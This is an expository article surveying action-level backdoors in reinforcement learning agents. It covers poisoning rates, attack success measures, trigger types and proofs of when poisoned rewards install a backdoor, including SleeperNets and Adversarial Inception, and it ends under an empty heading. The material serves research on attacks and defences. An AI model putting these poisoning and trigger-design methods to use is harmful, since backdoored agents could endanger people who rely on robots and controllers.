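# Action-level backdoors in reinforcement learning agents

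## Reinforcement learning, data poisoning and how backdoors are measured

An action-level backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a reinforcement learning agent during training. The agent behaves normally until it observes a trigger chosen by the attacker, then takes one particular action regardless of the consequences. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. It is used to play video games, steer mobile robots and make legged machines walk. Researchers demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017, and *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to agents that play Atari games.

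### The reinforcement learning loop

Small delivery robots already carry parcels along pavements. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) shows one among the autonomous robots now in use. For illustration, we can suppose that a reinforcement learning agent makes such a robot's driving decisions.

The robot reaches a road crossing. Its camera and distance sensors supply an observation, which shows a kerb ahead and a car some way off to the left. The agent uses that observation to choose an action, such as waiting. One time step later, the car is closer, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number scoring the step just taken. It then chooses again, and the loop repeats until the robot delivers the parcel or the trip ends some other way. Many papers call the observation the "state", but strictly, the state is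 the full situation and the observation is the part of it that the sensors pick up.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook (2018), reduces reinforcement learning to three signals: the actions an agent sends out and the states and rewards it receives. The chapter places the calculation of rewards outside the agent, because the rewards define the task and the agent must not be able to change them. The agent learns about its task only through the states and rewards it receives, so a person who can tamper with them during training can change what it learns.

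The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights. The agent tries actions, and the learning algorithm makes those that led to more reward more likely, without being given the right action for each situation. The reward often comes late, as in chess, where a player learns the result only at the end of the game. The algorithm then has to work out which earlier actions contributed to the reward.

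### Return, discount and value

An agent that grabbed the largest reward at every step would do badly at most tasks, since a good move now can spoil everything later. What it tries to maximise is the return, the total reward it collects from the present moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less. In the notation of *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the return from time t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

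Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 the agent maximizes only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it gives later rewards more weight. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end, if the rewards are bounded.

Now put numbers on the crossing. Each step costs the robot 1 point, delivery earns 10, and γ is 0.9. If the robot waits one step, crosses on the next and delivers on the third, its rewards are −1, −1 and 10, and its return is

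−1 + (0.9 × −1) + (0.81 × 10) = 6.2.

Crossing at once saves a step. If the road stays clear, the rewards are −1 and 10, for a discounted return of −1 + 9 = 8. But if one time in ten a car hits the robot, and it loses 50 points instead of making the delivery, the return on that trip is −1 − 45 = −46. The average return from crossing at once is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−46) = 2.6, compared with 6.2 for waiting.

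Those averages are called values. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy, and the value of an action is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. A well-trained robot waits at this crossing because waiting has the higher value. A robot with a backdoor whose target action is "go forward" would normally wait too, but it would drive into the road when the trigger was in view.

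### Why agents learn in simulators

Reinforcement learning takes many trials, and some errors are expensive. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, say that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous running on a physical robot. The robot would wear out and fall over, and someone would have to reset it. Training in a simulator avoids nearly all of these problems. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe simulators that run thousands of virtual robots at once on graphics processors, and credit such training with drone-racing policies that beat human champions.

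No simulator exactly reproduces friction, sensor noise, lighting or falling battery voltage, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. Roboticists call this mismatch between simulation and the real world the reality gap, and it affects backdoors as well as ordinary skills. A trigger that works on perfectly rendered images may not work through a real camera, so success rates measured in simulation are weaker evidence about physical robots than they appear to be.

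Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that practitioners commonly train on simulators or cloud machines that someone else built or runs. They consider a developer who releases a doctored simulator. This developer would not control everything, because many robotics simulators only receive actions and return states, and the user's own code computes the rewards. A threat model sets out what an attacker can see and change, and threat models differ widely across published attacks.

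### Data poisoning and the first backdoors

Data poisoning means tampering with the data a system learns from. The crudest version makes the system perform worse, and its owner notices. A backdoor is harder to notice because the poisoned system keeps its ordinary skill and learns one extra response to a trigger that only the attacker expects to use.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made the idea widely known with work on road signs. In its scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train an image classifier, a network that takes a picture and outputs a label. The customer does not fully trust the firm, so they hold back some images and accept the network only if it labels those accurately enough. To play the dishonest firm, Gu and colleagues added altered copies of training images to the training set, each with a small mark and the attacker's chosen label in place of the true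 one, and then trained the network as usual. A network learns whatever regularities help it match its labels, and the link between the mark and a label such as "speed limit" is easy to learn. The attack did not change the network's design, so the extra behaviour was stored in the weights along with everything else the network had learned.

Gu and colleagues' classifier sorted American traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of stop signs marked with a yellow square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the backdoor can work outside the dataset, but not how often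 it does.

The customer's test misses the backdoor because none of the held-back images carries the mark, so high accuracy on them doesn't show how the model handles marked images. Average accuracy can also hide a drop on one type of sign. When the mark was a picture of a bomb, average clean accuracy slipped only to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each type of sign separately would have had reason to suspect a problem but wouldn't have known its cause.

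The backdoor also survived some retraining, though in a weaker form that reduced accuracy on marked signs. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was then 74.9% on unmarked signs and 61.6% on marked ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network derived from a clean one.

In all these cases the model outputs a label, and any harm depends on what another system does with that label, whereas a reinforcement learning agent outputs actions directly.

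### Three measures

Papers on backdoors in agents report three numbers again and again. They look simpler than they are.

**Poisoning rate** is the share of training steps or data that the attacker alters. It can be very small for reinforcement learning agents. Kiourti and colleagues altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, and *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) reports successful attacks at rates below 0.05%. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 5% on a physical wheeled robot. Outside reinforcement learning, Vassilev, in slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the share that can induce failures in generative AI at about 0.001%.

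A low poisoning rate mainly means that someone looking through the training data would find little. It doesn't mean that the attack is easy. A small share of a huge total can still be a lot of data, as with the 20,000 altered states. The rate also doesn't measure how much access the attacker needs, and the *SleeperNets* threat model assumes that the attacker already has access to the computer on which the agent trains. Papers also calculate the rate differently. In the doctored-simulator experiments, it covers only the steps on which the trigger appears, although in one simulated task the attack disturbed a further 0.3% of steps.

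**Benign return** is the return a backdoored agent earns when no trigger is present. It is meaningful only when compared with the return of a clean agent on the same task. The attacker needs the two to be close because the owner will test the agent before deploying it, almost certainly without the trigger, and won't deploy an agent that drives badly. Benign return therefore serves the same purpose as clean accuracy in the road-sign example.

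An attack's success rate means little without its benign return, as an experiment by Rathbun, Lin and colleagues shows. They trained a wheeled robot in simulation to get through an intersection without hitting another vehicle. One attack made the agent take the target action 99.8% of the time when the trigger was present, the highest rate in the comparison. But its average benign return was 158.6, compared with 238.4 for clean agents, and Rathbun and colleagues judged it easy to detect. Another attack succeeded 92.3% of the time and kept a benign return of 226.7, which makes it the more worrying of the two. The 158.6 average had a standard deviation of 137.7 across repeated training runs and test trips, so some of those agents may have driven normally while others failed outright.

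Return has no common scale across tasks. A good return is in the thousands for one simulated walking robot and slightly below zero for a simulated arm. Some studies instead report how often the agent completes its task. In the main experiment of Huang and colleagues, the robot reached its goal on 91.1% of trials without their backdoor and 89.1% with it.

**Attack success rate** is how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. For an agent with a small set of actions, it is usually defined as the probability of the target action, averaged over states in which the agent observes the trigger. A clean agent will sometimes take the same action because it suits the task, so Kiourti and colleagues also counted how often a clean agent took it.

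Target actions are harder to count in robots, because a speed or steering angle can take any value in a range and the agent will almost never match the target exactly. Papers therefore set a tolerance. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues accept an action if every component is within 0.2 of the target. *Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of how certain adjustments to training affect backdoors, uses 0.1 for one task and 0.05 for the rest. The same agent would score higher with a tolerance of 0.2 than with either of the smaller ones.

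A larger difference is what counts as one attempt. Most simulation studies count per step, reporting how often the agent chose the target action when the trigger was in view. Huang and colleagues count per trial, reporting the share of runs in which the robot carried out the target behaviour after observing the trigger. Their main result, 83.5% on a physical robot, therefore can't be ranked against the 92.3% from the simulated intersection.

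Per-step and per-trial success rates can differ widely. Suppose an agent takes the target action on 92% of triggered steps, the trigger stays in view for ten steps, and the steps are independent. If a trial counts as a success only when all ten actions match, the per-trial rate is 0.92^10, or about 43%. If one matching action is enough, the rate is almost 100%. Real steps are not independent, since an awkward camera angle on one step is likely to persist on the next, so no fixed formula converts one rate into the other.

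Neither rate measures harm. One wrong action may do no damage if the agent can recover on the next step, so Kiourti and colleagues also recorded how many consecutive triggered states it took for the game-playing agent to lose a life.

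## What an action-level backdoor is and how it differs from a backdoor in a classifier

The formal definition of an action-level backdoor requires the agent to take the target action when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. Attack success rate corresponds to the first condition and benign return to the second.

### The formal definition

Write s for a state and δ(s) for the same state with the trigger added. The target action is a⁺, the backdoored policy is π⁺, and π is the policy that the same training would have produced without an attacker. For an agent that picks from a fixed list of actions, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea define attack success as the average, over states s, of

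π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)),

which is the probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. The attacker tries to make this average as large as possible. It reaches its maximum of 1 only if the agent takes the target action in every triggered state.

An average below 1 is harder to interpret because different backdoors can have the same average. Suppose a delivery robot meets 20 kinds of situation equally often. The average is 0.95 if the robot takes the target action with probability 0.95 in all of them, but also if it always takes the target action in 19 of them and never in the twentieth. If the twentieth is a busy road crossing, the second backdoor can't send the robot into traffic.

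For continuous actions such as steering angles, an exact match is too much to ask. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, a general method for planting action-level backdoors, instead ask for a small average distance between the agent's action and the target:

‖π⁺(δ(s)) − a⁺‖.

The choice of distance measure slightly affects which actions count as successes. Ma and colleagues use straight-line distance, whereas Rathbun, Lin and colleagues use the largest error in any one component. For example, if an action has two components, speed and steering, and each misses its target by 0.15, the largest error is 0.15 but the straight-line distance is √(0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.21. With a tolerance of 0.2, the action is a success by largest error but a failure by straight-line distance.

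Researchers also define the second condition, normal behaviour without the trigger, in two ways. Ma and colleagues compare the action probabilities of π⁺ and π in each state without the trigger and require the difference to be small. Both papers led by Rathbun compare values instead, requiring the two policies to have about the same expected return from each normal state. The first version is stricter because two policies with identical action probabilities everywhere must have identical values, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, a robot may earn the same return whether it passes a lamp post on the left or the right. The value version is closer to what an owner can check, because the owner can measure return but usually has no clean copy of the agent to compare it with.

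Kiourti and colleagues add a third condition, that the trigger should make little difference to a clean agent. Without this condition, a sticker covering the camera lens would look like a backdoor trigger, since any robot would drive badly with its view blocked.

The definition does not require harm. A policy that meets both conditions takes the target action "despite any severe consequences", as Rathbun, Lin and colleagues put it, but also when there are no consequences. Kiourti and colleagues included harm in the attacker's objective, which was to reduce the agent's return as much as possible. They also studied an "untargeted" attack that makes the agent act at random when it observes the trigger. This attack falls outside the definition because it has no target action.

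### One activation, from camera to wheels

Suppose an attacker has given the delivery robot a backdoor whose trigger is a particular sticker and whose target action is "go forward". The robot is again waiting at a road crossing with a car approaching, and the sticker is on a lamp post across the road.

The camera records an image that includes the sticker. The robot's software resizes the image and combines it with the distance readings to form the observation. The policy network takes this observation and outputs a probability for each action. The control program uses these probabilities to pick an action and sends it to the motors, which turn the wheels. One time step later, the camera records a new image from slightly further into the road.

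The table gives invented probabilities for that first step. The car is equally close in all four columns.

| Action | Clean agent, no sticker | Clean agent, sticker | Backdoored agent, no sticker | Backdoored agent, sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Go forward | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Turn back | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The first and third columns are nearly the same, so a test without the sticker would not distinguish the two agents. The clean agent hardly responds to the sticker, which satisfies the third condition. Only the backdoored agent changes its choice when the sticker appears, even though the car is still plainly visible in its observation.

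If the control program samples an action from these probabilities, the robot goes forward 95% of the time. If it always takes the most probable action, the robot goes forward every time, and would do so even if the probability of going forward were only 0.51. The same network can therefore have two different attack success rates, depending on how the program chooses actions.

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, a study of backdoors in two-player games, first wrote a policy with an explicit switch between normal and harmful behaviour. They pointed out that a user could easily find such a switch in the program, so they trained a single neural network to imitate both behaviours. The backdoor in this network exists only in its weights. The network runs the same calculation whether or not the trigger is present, and no line of code checks for the trigger.

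### The comparison with classifier backdoors

In both Gu and colleagues' road-sign classifier and the robot, the trigger is part of the input, the backdoor is in the network's weights, and ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger. A policy network that chooses from a short list of actions even has the same form as a classifier, since it takes in an image and outputs a probability for each option.

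Some writers call a backdoor in a classifier an "input-level" backdoor to contrast it with the action-level kind. The name is imprecise because it describes where the trigger is, and an action-level backdoor also has its trigger in the input. It is also easy to confuse with "observation-level", which *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences, uses for any trigger that fits inside a single observation, including triggers for agents. Classifier and action-level backdoors are better distinguished by what they do once the trigger is present.

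A classifier backdoor ties the trigger to a label, whereas an action-level backdoor ties it to an action that the agent carries out. Action-level backdoors are harder to test for because few situations have one correct action. A customer can count a classifier's errors on photographs of road signs, since each photograph has one correct label, but an owner who sees a robot do something odd can't be sure that it was a mistake.

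Attackers also teach the link between the trigger and the response differently. In a poisoned image dataset, the false label gives the network the attacker's answer. A reinforcement learning agent normally receives no such answers, so the attacker has to make the target action lead to high reward whenever the trigger is present. Most published attacks change the rewards themselves, while Rathbun, Lin and colleagues use a doctored simulator that changes what happens after the agent acts.

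Learning through experience makes the attack less certain to succeed. An agent can't learn that an action earns a reward without trying it. An agent with three actions to choose from will soon try them all, but one that sets a continuous speed and steering angle may almost never come near the target action. Ma and colleagues identify this as a cause of failed attacks on agents with continuous actions. Learning the backdoor also competes with learning the real task, because both use the same network. In their experiments, a larger reward for the target action tended to strengthen the backdoor and weaken the agent's performance on the real task.

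The contrast is weaker in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent never acts during training and learns from a fixed dataset of earlier experience. *BAFFLE* (2022) studies backdoors that an attacker hides in such datasets. This is similar to poisoning an image dataset, although the records contain actions and rewards as well as observations.

Another difference is that an agent's output affects its later inputs. A classifier's label for one photograph doesn't change the next photograph in the test set, but a robot that drives forward sees a different scene from one that waits. *Stop-and-Go* (2020) shows how the effects of a single action can spread. It simulates an automated car that learned to relieve traffic congestion but has a backdoor that certain traffic conditions activate. In one case, the triggered car braked at 2.1 m/s² and then sped up again, when it would normally have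 accelerated at 0.18 m/s². Within about 20 seconds, waves of stop-and-go traffic had formed, and some vehicles came to a halt. Without the trigger, the same controller still relieved congestion.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, another paper on defences, consider backdoors in agents particularly dangerous because a sequence of decisions can turn a small change in behaviour into a catastrophe. The loop can also limit the damage, because after one wrong step the trigger may be out of view, and the agent then goes back to its normal policy. Whether it recovers depends on the situation and on how well it learned to handle states that a normal agent rarely reaches, such as standing in the middle of a road.

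The difference between agents and classifiers is also smaller in practice than in theory, since engineers can put a classifier inside a control system. If a car brakes or accelerates according to how it classifies a road sign, a false label will change what its camera records next. But the rest of the car's software, not the backdoor, determines that response, and it may ignore a label that conflicts with a map or another sensor.

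The harm a backdoor does therefore depends on when the attacker activates it. In the crossing example, waiting returns 6.2 on average. If the road is clear, going forward at once returns 8, so activating the backdoor raises the robot's return by 1.8 points. If a car is about to hit the robot, going forward returns −46, so activation lowers the return by 52.2 points. Both activations count as successes because the agent took the target action each time. An attacker who can choose the moment may therefore need very few activations. Cui, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *BadRL* that infrequent activation during testing was enough to degrade agents substantially on several standard tasks. With a classifier, timing matters only through whatever system uses the label.

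### Action-level and policy-level backdoors

Ma and colleagues divide backdoors in agents into two types. An action-level backdoor ties each trigger to one action, and their example is a self-driving car that makes a sharp turn at a critical moment. A policy-level backdoor ties each trigger to a whole way of behaving. In their example, a car that should be going to a school heads for a hospital instead, and can take any route there.

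Action-level and policy-level backdoors are mathematically close. A policy-level backdoor switches the agent from its normal policy to a second policy, which chooses actions according to the situation. If the second policy gives the same action in every situation, the backdoor is action-level. In practice, the two types differ in whether the agent must remember the trigger. A sharp turn takes one step, so an action-level backdoor that causes one needs no memory of the trigger afterwards. Under a policy-level backdoor that sends it to the hospital, the agent must keep driving there after the trigger is out of view, so Ma and colleagues say that it needs a network that can retain information over time.

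They consider action-level backdoors the greater threat because an attacker can switch them on and off at particular steps. They also argue that an attacker can pursue a new goal without retraining the agent. The attacker could in principle redirect the car from the hospital to a supermarket, but would have to present the right trigger at every important junction, which means following the car or having access to its sensor data. A policy-level trigger might need to appear only once, so which type is more dangerous depends on how much contact the attacker has with the agent after deployment.

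Ma and colleagues also say that action-level attacks usually need less control over training. Their own attack still requires considerable access, since the attacker has to alter what the agent observes and edit its stored experience.

*BACKDOORL* is the standard example of a policy-level backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained agents to play four simulated contests between humanoids or four-legged "ants". In two versions of Run to Goal, each agent tries to cross its own finish line first. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent tries to block the other, and in Sumo, each tries to make the other fall. The trigger was a short sequence of legal moves by the opponent. The victim saw their effects through its ordinary inputs, and nobody edited its observations.

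Wang and colleagues trained one agent to lose as quickly as possible, and recorded games in which the victim's side played to win until the opponent showed the trigger and then played to lose. The victim, a network with memory, learned to copy these recordings. Losing quickly mattered because the network's memory of the trigger fades. In all four games, the agent trained to lose did so in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing.

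The results below come from 1,000 simulated games for each contest. Each cell shows the victim's rate without the trigger and then with it.

| Contest | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 45.0% → 73.8% | 5.1% → 2.4% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% → 9.9% | 52.2% → 20.8% | 0.7% → 69.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 49.9% → 17.0% | 50.1% → 83.0% | 0% → 0% |
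| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.1% → 10.9% | 29.7% → 34.4% | 42.2% → 54.7% |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a drop of 17% to 37% in the winning rate, measured in percentage points. As a share of the games the victim would otherwise have won, the drop is larger, ranging from about 52% in Run to Goal with ants to 79% with humanoids.

A backdoor can lower the victim's winning rate without making it lose more often. In Run to Goal with humanoids, the victim lost less often when the opponent showed the trigger, and most games ended in a tie. The backdoor was meant to make the victim lose, but it usually only stopped it from winning. It worked as intended in You Shall Not Pass, where ties are impossible and the victim lost every game it didn't win.

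Even without the trigger, the backdoored agent did worse than a clean agent in Sumo, winning 28.1% of its games compared with 35.5%. In the other three contests, the gap was about one percentage point or less. The published results include no figures for a clean agent facing an opponent that shows the trigger, so they don't separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the opponent's changed play.

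These numbers measure how games ended. They are not attack success rates in the action-level sense, because a victim could lose through many different sequences of actions.

### How adversarial examples differ

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a normally trained network gets it wrong. It exploits a weakness that training left by accident. The attacker does not interfere with training and works out the change after the network has been trained. Kiourti and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes do this without seeing inside the network, and that adversarial examples also work against reinforcement learning agents.

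Adversarial attacks on agents can look very similar to a backdoor in their effects. Earlier attacks mostly tried to lower an agent's rewards, but those in *RAT* aim to steer it into specific behaviours. Ma and colleagues describe earlier work on "adversarial policies", in which one player learns to behave in ways that lead another into poor decisions. Such policies have beaten Go programs that play better than any human. The attack in *BACKDOORL* also defeats an agent through its opponent's behaviour, but only after someone has trained the agent to respond to that behaviour.

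The third condition of Kiourti and colleagues helps to distinguish a backdoor from a natural weakness. If the same pattern also misleads a clean agent, the problem is a natural weakness, but if only the suspect agent responds, a backdoor is more likely. Retraining from scratch in a trustworthy environment will remove a backdoor, but the new agent may well have the same natural weaknesses as the old one.

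An attacker who plants a backdoor during training can choose a trigger that will be easy to produce later, whereas one who uses adversarial examples has to find an input that works on the finished network.

### Kinds of trigger

*PNAct* (2025), a study of backdoors in agents trained to respect safety limits, gives three examples of triggers: a coloured patch in an image, a red sports car in a video and a fixed sequence of words in a text. It also distinguishes two ways of activating a backdoor, by changing the agent's input directly or by changing its surroundings. Changing the input requires access to the data passing from the sensors to the agent, while changing the surroundings may only require the attacker to be where the agent operates.

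Image patches are the simplest kind of trigger. Kiourti and colleagues altered a few pixels in a corner of the game screen. This is easy in an Atari simulator, where software supplies the whole image, but on a real robot it would mean breaking into the camera feed. A physical object avoids that problem because the camera records it directly. However, the attacker then controls less of the observation, as Huang and colleagues found with printed triggers, because a printed pattern changes the camera image but not the robot's other readings.

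Both a patch and a printed pattern look out of place. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) asked whether something ordinary could also serve as a trigger. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern found within the set of observations that the normal environment can produce, while a "simple" trigger is found only outside that set. In the game Breakout, a greyed-out corner would be a simple trigger. A particular combination of ball speed, direction and position would be in-distribution, because it can come up in normal play.

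One experiment used a small grid world where an agent had to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A "river" of lava crossed the grid, with a gap to walk through, and the grid also had a separate line of three lava squares. The trigger was a layout in which this line met the river to form a cross or a T, and the agent was meant to walk into the lava when it saw that shape. The trained agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 trials without the trigger and went to the lava pattern in 94 of 100 trials with it. These results are for one agent in a very simple world, but they show that a network can learn to respond to an arrangement of ordinary objects.

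Action-level and policy-level backdoors are easier to tell apart in definitions than in experiments. Ma and colleagues list Ashcraft and Karra's work among action-level attacks, but its grid-world experiment fits that label poorly. The agent had to walk to the lava, and the right move depended on where it stood. Ashcraft and Karra also define a trigger as something that makes the agent pursue a different goal, which is closer to a policy-level backdoor.

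Ashcraft and Karra hypothesize, but did not test, that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect because many detection methods look for anomalies and these triggers aren't anomalous. The drawback for the attacker is that an ordinary feature can appear by chance. If it occurs on one step in 1,000, a 10,000-step test will activate the backdoor about ten times, and the owner may notice.

A trigger that appears by chance in a normal state can also make the definition's first and second conditions conflict, because the first requires the target action and the second requires normal behaviour. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea avoid this conflict in their theory by assuming that triggered states never occur in the normal task. They add that attacks can still work in practice if such states are rare enough during training.

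A trigger can also be spread over time. Yu, Yin and colleagues call a trigger "instant" if it fits in one step and "sequential" if it takes several. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Yu, Liu and colleagues studied a sequential trigger in a simulated cloud-computing system, where an agent assigned incoming jobs to machines. Their trigger was a set of relations between consecutive readings. To give an invented example, a small fall followed by a large rise could be a trigger even though each reading looked normal, so checking the readings one at a time would not reveal it.

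The agent needs some memory to recognise such a pattern, and Yu, Liu and colleagues used a network that carries information from one step to the next. They report an average attack success rate of 97.5% and average accuracy of 97.8% on clean data. Their backdoor falls between the action-level and policy-level types because it made the agent schedule jobs badly for a limited number of steps, with no single target action.

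Finally, the trigger can be another agent's behaviour, as in *BACKDOORL*. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, separates triggers that an attacker places directly in the observation from those that arise indirectly from the victim's interaction with another agent. The traffic study belongs partly in the second group, since Wang and colleagues note that its attacker could activate the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down a nearby vehicle. They also point out that someone driving a car can change what another car's camera sees but can't make a landmark disappear.

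## What has been proved about when the trigger works

An agent can learn to drive into traffic even when its learning algorithm works correctly. The algorithm does not measure harm or distinguish experience that an attacker has altered from any other experience. If going forward gave the best return in training whenever the sticker was in view, then going forward is the correct solution to the training problem.

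A proof that an attack succeeds is therefore about optimal policies. The attacker must alter the training task so that its optimal policy is the backdoored one, and a competent learner will then tend towards that policy. Three papers led by Ethan Rathbun of Northeastern University take this approach, and each assumes an attacker with different powers.

### Why fixed rewards can fail

Most early attacks gave the agent a fixed bonus, c, for taking the target action in a triggered state and a fixed penalty, −c, for any other action. Kiourti and colleagues used +1 and −1. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea used two small counterexamples to prove that no single combination of c and poisoning rate works in every task.

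In one, the agent faces a single choice at the start. The target action earns c and ends the episode. The other action costs c immediately but leads to a state called "Survive", where the agent can earn c on every later step for ever. If it does so, the other action has a value of

−c + γc/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9, that is 8c, compared with c for the target action, so a return-maximising agent ignores the trigger. The published calculation doesn't discount the first reward in Survive, so the target action has the lower return whenever γ is above 1/2. Discounting that reward once, as the usual definition of return requires, raises the threshold to 2/3. The counterexample holds either way, since agents commonly train with a γ of 0.9 or more.

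In the other counterexample, the attack changes the agent's normal behaviour. A fast route and a slow route lead to the same finish, which gives a reward of c, and the slow route passes through one extra state. At each state along the way, the trigger appears with probability β, the poisoning rate, and the agent can then earn a bonus of c by taking the target action, so the slow route offers one more chance of a bonus. If c is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the fast route is worth 0.81 and the slow one 0.73 without the attack. With the attack, they are worth 0.99 and 1.07, so the agent learns to take the slow route even when no trigger is in view. This happens whenever γ is greater than 1 − β.

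That condition is hard to meet at the poisoning rates in published attacks. At a rate of 0.05%, γ would have to exceed 0.9995. But a larger bonus makes the problem more likely. At the same rate, with γ at 0.99, the agent prefers the slow route if the bonus is more than 20 times the prize for finishing.

The two counterexamples show that a small bonus may not outweigh what the agent gives up by taking the target action, while a large one can distort what the agent does the rest of the time. For any fixed bonus, there is some task on which it fails, but an attacker who knows the task may be able to find a fixed bonus that works there.

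### The *SleeperNets* guarantee

*SleeperNets* replaces the fixed rewards with rewards that adapt to the agent's current policy. In a triggered state, they cancel out whatever future return the agent would otherwise expect, which leaves 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The proof rests on a lemma that follows from this. In the notation used earlier, the value of a triggered state under any policy π is

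V(δ(s)) = π(a⁺ | δ(s)),

which is the probability that the policy takes the target action there. If a policy goes forward 60% of the time when it observes the sticker, the triggered state has a value of 0.6. The value can't exceed 1, because no probability can, and it reaches 1 only when the agent is certain to take the target action. An optimal policy therefore takes the target action with certainty in every triggered state.

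A companion lemma shows that, in normal states, every policy has the same value in the altered task as in the real one. A policy is therefore optimal in those states during altered training if and only if it is optimal in them in the real task. Together, the two results give the attacker a reliable trigger and normal behaviour without it. Both hold for any task with a discount factor below 1, and Rathbun, Amato and Oprea give a separate argument for episodes of fixed length.

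The guarantee requires that the attacker can change both observations and rewards, and knows the value of the agent's current policy in every state. A real attacker can only estimate those values. Triggered states must never occur in the normal task. The trigger must also be reversible, so that each triggered state corresponds to exactly one normal state. Strictly, an opaque patch on a camera image breaks this condition, because two scenes that differ only behind the patch become identical. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea report that the condition doesn't hinder the attack in practice.

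The theorem sets no minimum on how often the trigger must appear in training, because it concerns optimal policies, regardless of how long they would take to find. A real agent needs enough triggered steps to learn from.

Another limitation is that the altered rewards can become arbitrarily large, because they have to offset everything the agent could otherwise gain. In some tasks, that gain is large.

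### When rewards have a ceiling

Many tasks have a natural minimum and maximum reward, and training programs often clip rewards to a narrow range. If a game's rewards always fall between 0 and 1, a reward of 50 will either be clipped to 1 or expose the attacker. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) uses a two-action task to show why these limits defeat earlier attacks.

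The target action ends the episode with no reward. The alternative leads to a state that pays 1 on every later step, so its return is

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

Suppose the attacker can alter the reward for the agent's choice but must keep it between 0 and 1. The attacker's strongest option is to give a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for the alternative. The alternative still leads to all the later rewards.

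| Discount factor γ | Most the target action can be worth | Value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99 |

At a γ of 0.9, the attacker would have to give the target action a reward of more than 9, but the limit is 1. Adaptive rewards do no better than fixed ones because the same limit applies to both. Some earlier attacks also force the agent to take the target action more often during training, which gives the agent more experience of the action but doesn't increase the action's value.

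A similar result already existed for attacks that have no trigger and try to install a whole policy. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved that changing rewards is enough if the rewards have no limits. When rewards are limited, they found tasks where changing only the rewards fails and tasks where changing only the agent's actions fails. An attacker who can change both can install any policy, against any learning algorithm that meets a standard efficiency condition. The tampering required grows roughly with the square root of the number of training episodes, so 100 times as much training requires about ten times as much tampering.

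*Adversarial Inception* also gives the attacker an extra power, the ability to alter the record of the agent's actions, so the training data no longer shows the target action's real consequences. In the two-action task with γ at 0.9, the target action appears to be worth 10 and the alternative 9. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato prove that the attack can succeed within the reward limits in any task where the agent picks from a list of actions. The target action is optimal in every triggered state, and an optimal policy for the altered task is also optimal in the real task's normal states.

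Their proof has a gap, though. It shows only that the target action is at least as good as every other action, which allows ties, and its algebra leaves out the reward limits. Restoring the limits doesn't make the target action worse than the alternatives, but it can produce a tie. This happens, for example, when the task gives its minimum reward on two steps in a row, as many games do when nothing is scored. The altered rewards then can't favour the target action over the best alternative, so an optimal agent could choose either. The attack that Rathbun, Oprea and Amato tested changes the rewards more than the one they analysed, so their experiments don't directly test the theorem.

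The proof also assumes that the attacker knows which action is best in each state. In a simulated highway-merging task, average attack success rose from about 62% to 93% when the attacker had good estimates of the best actions from the start instead of learning them during training.

### A guarantee without access to rewards

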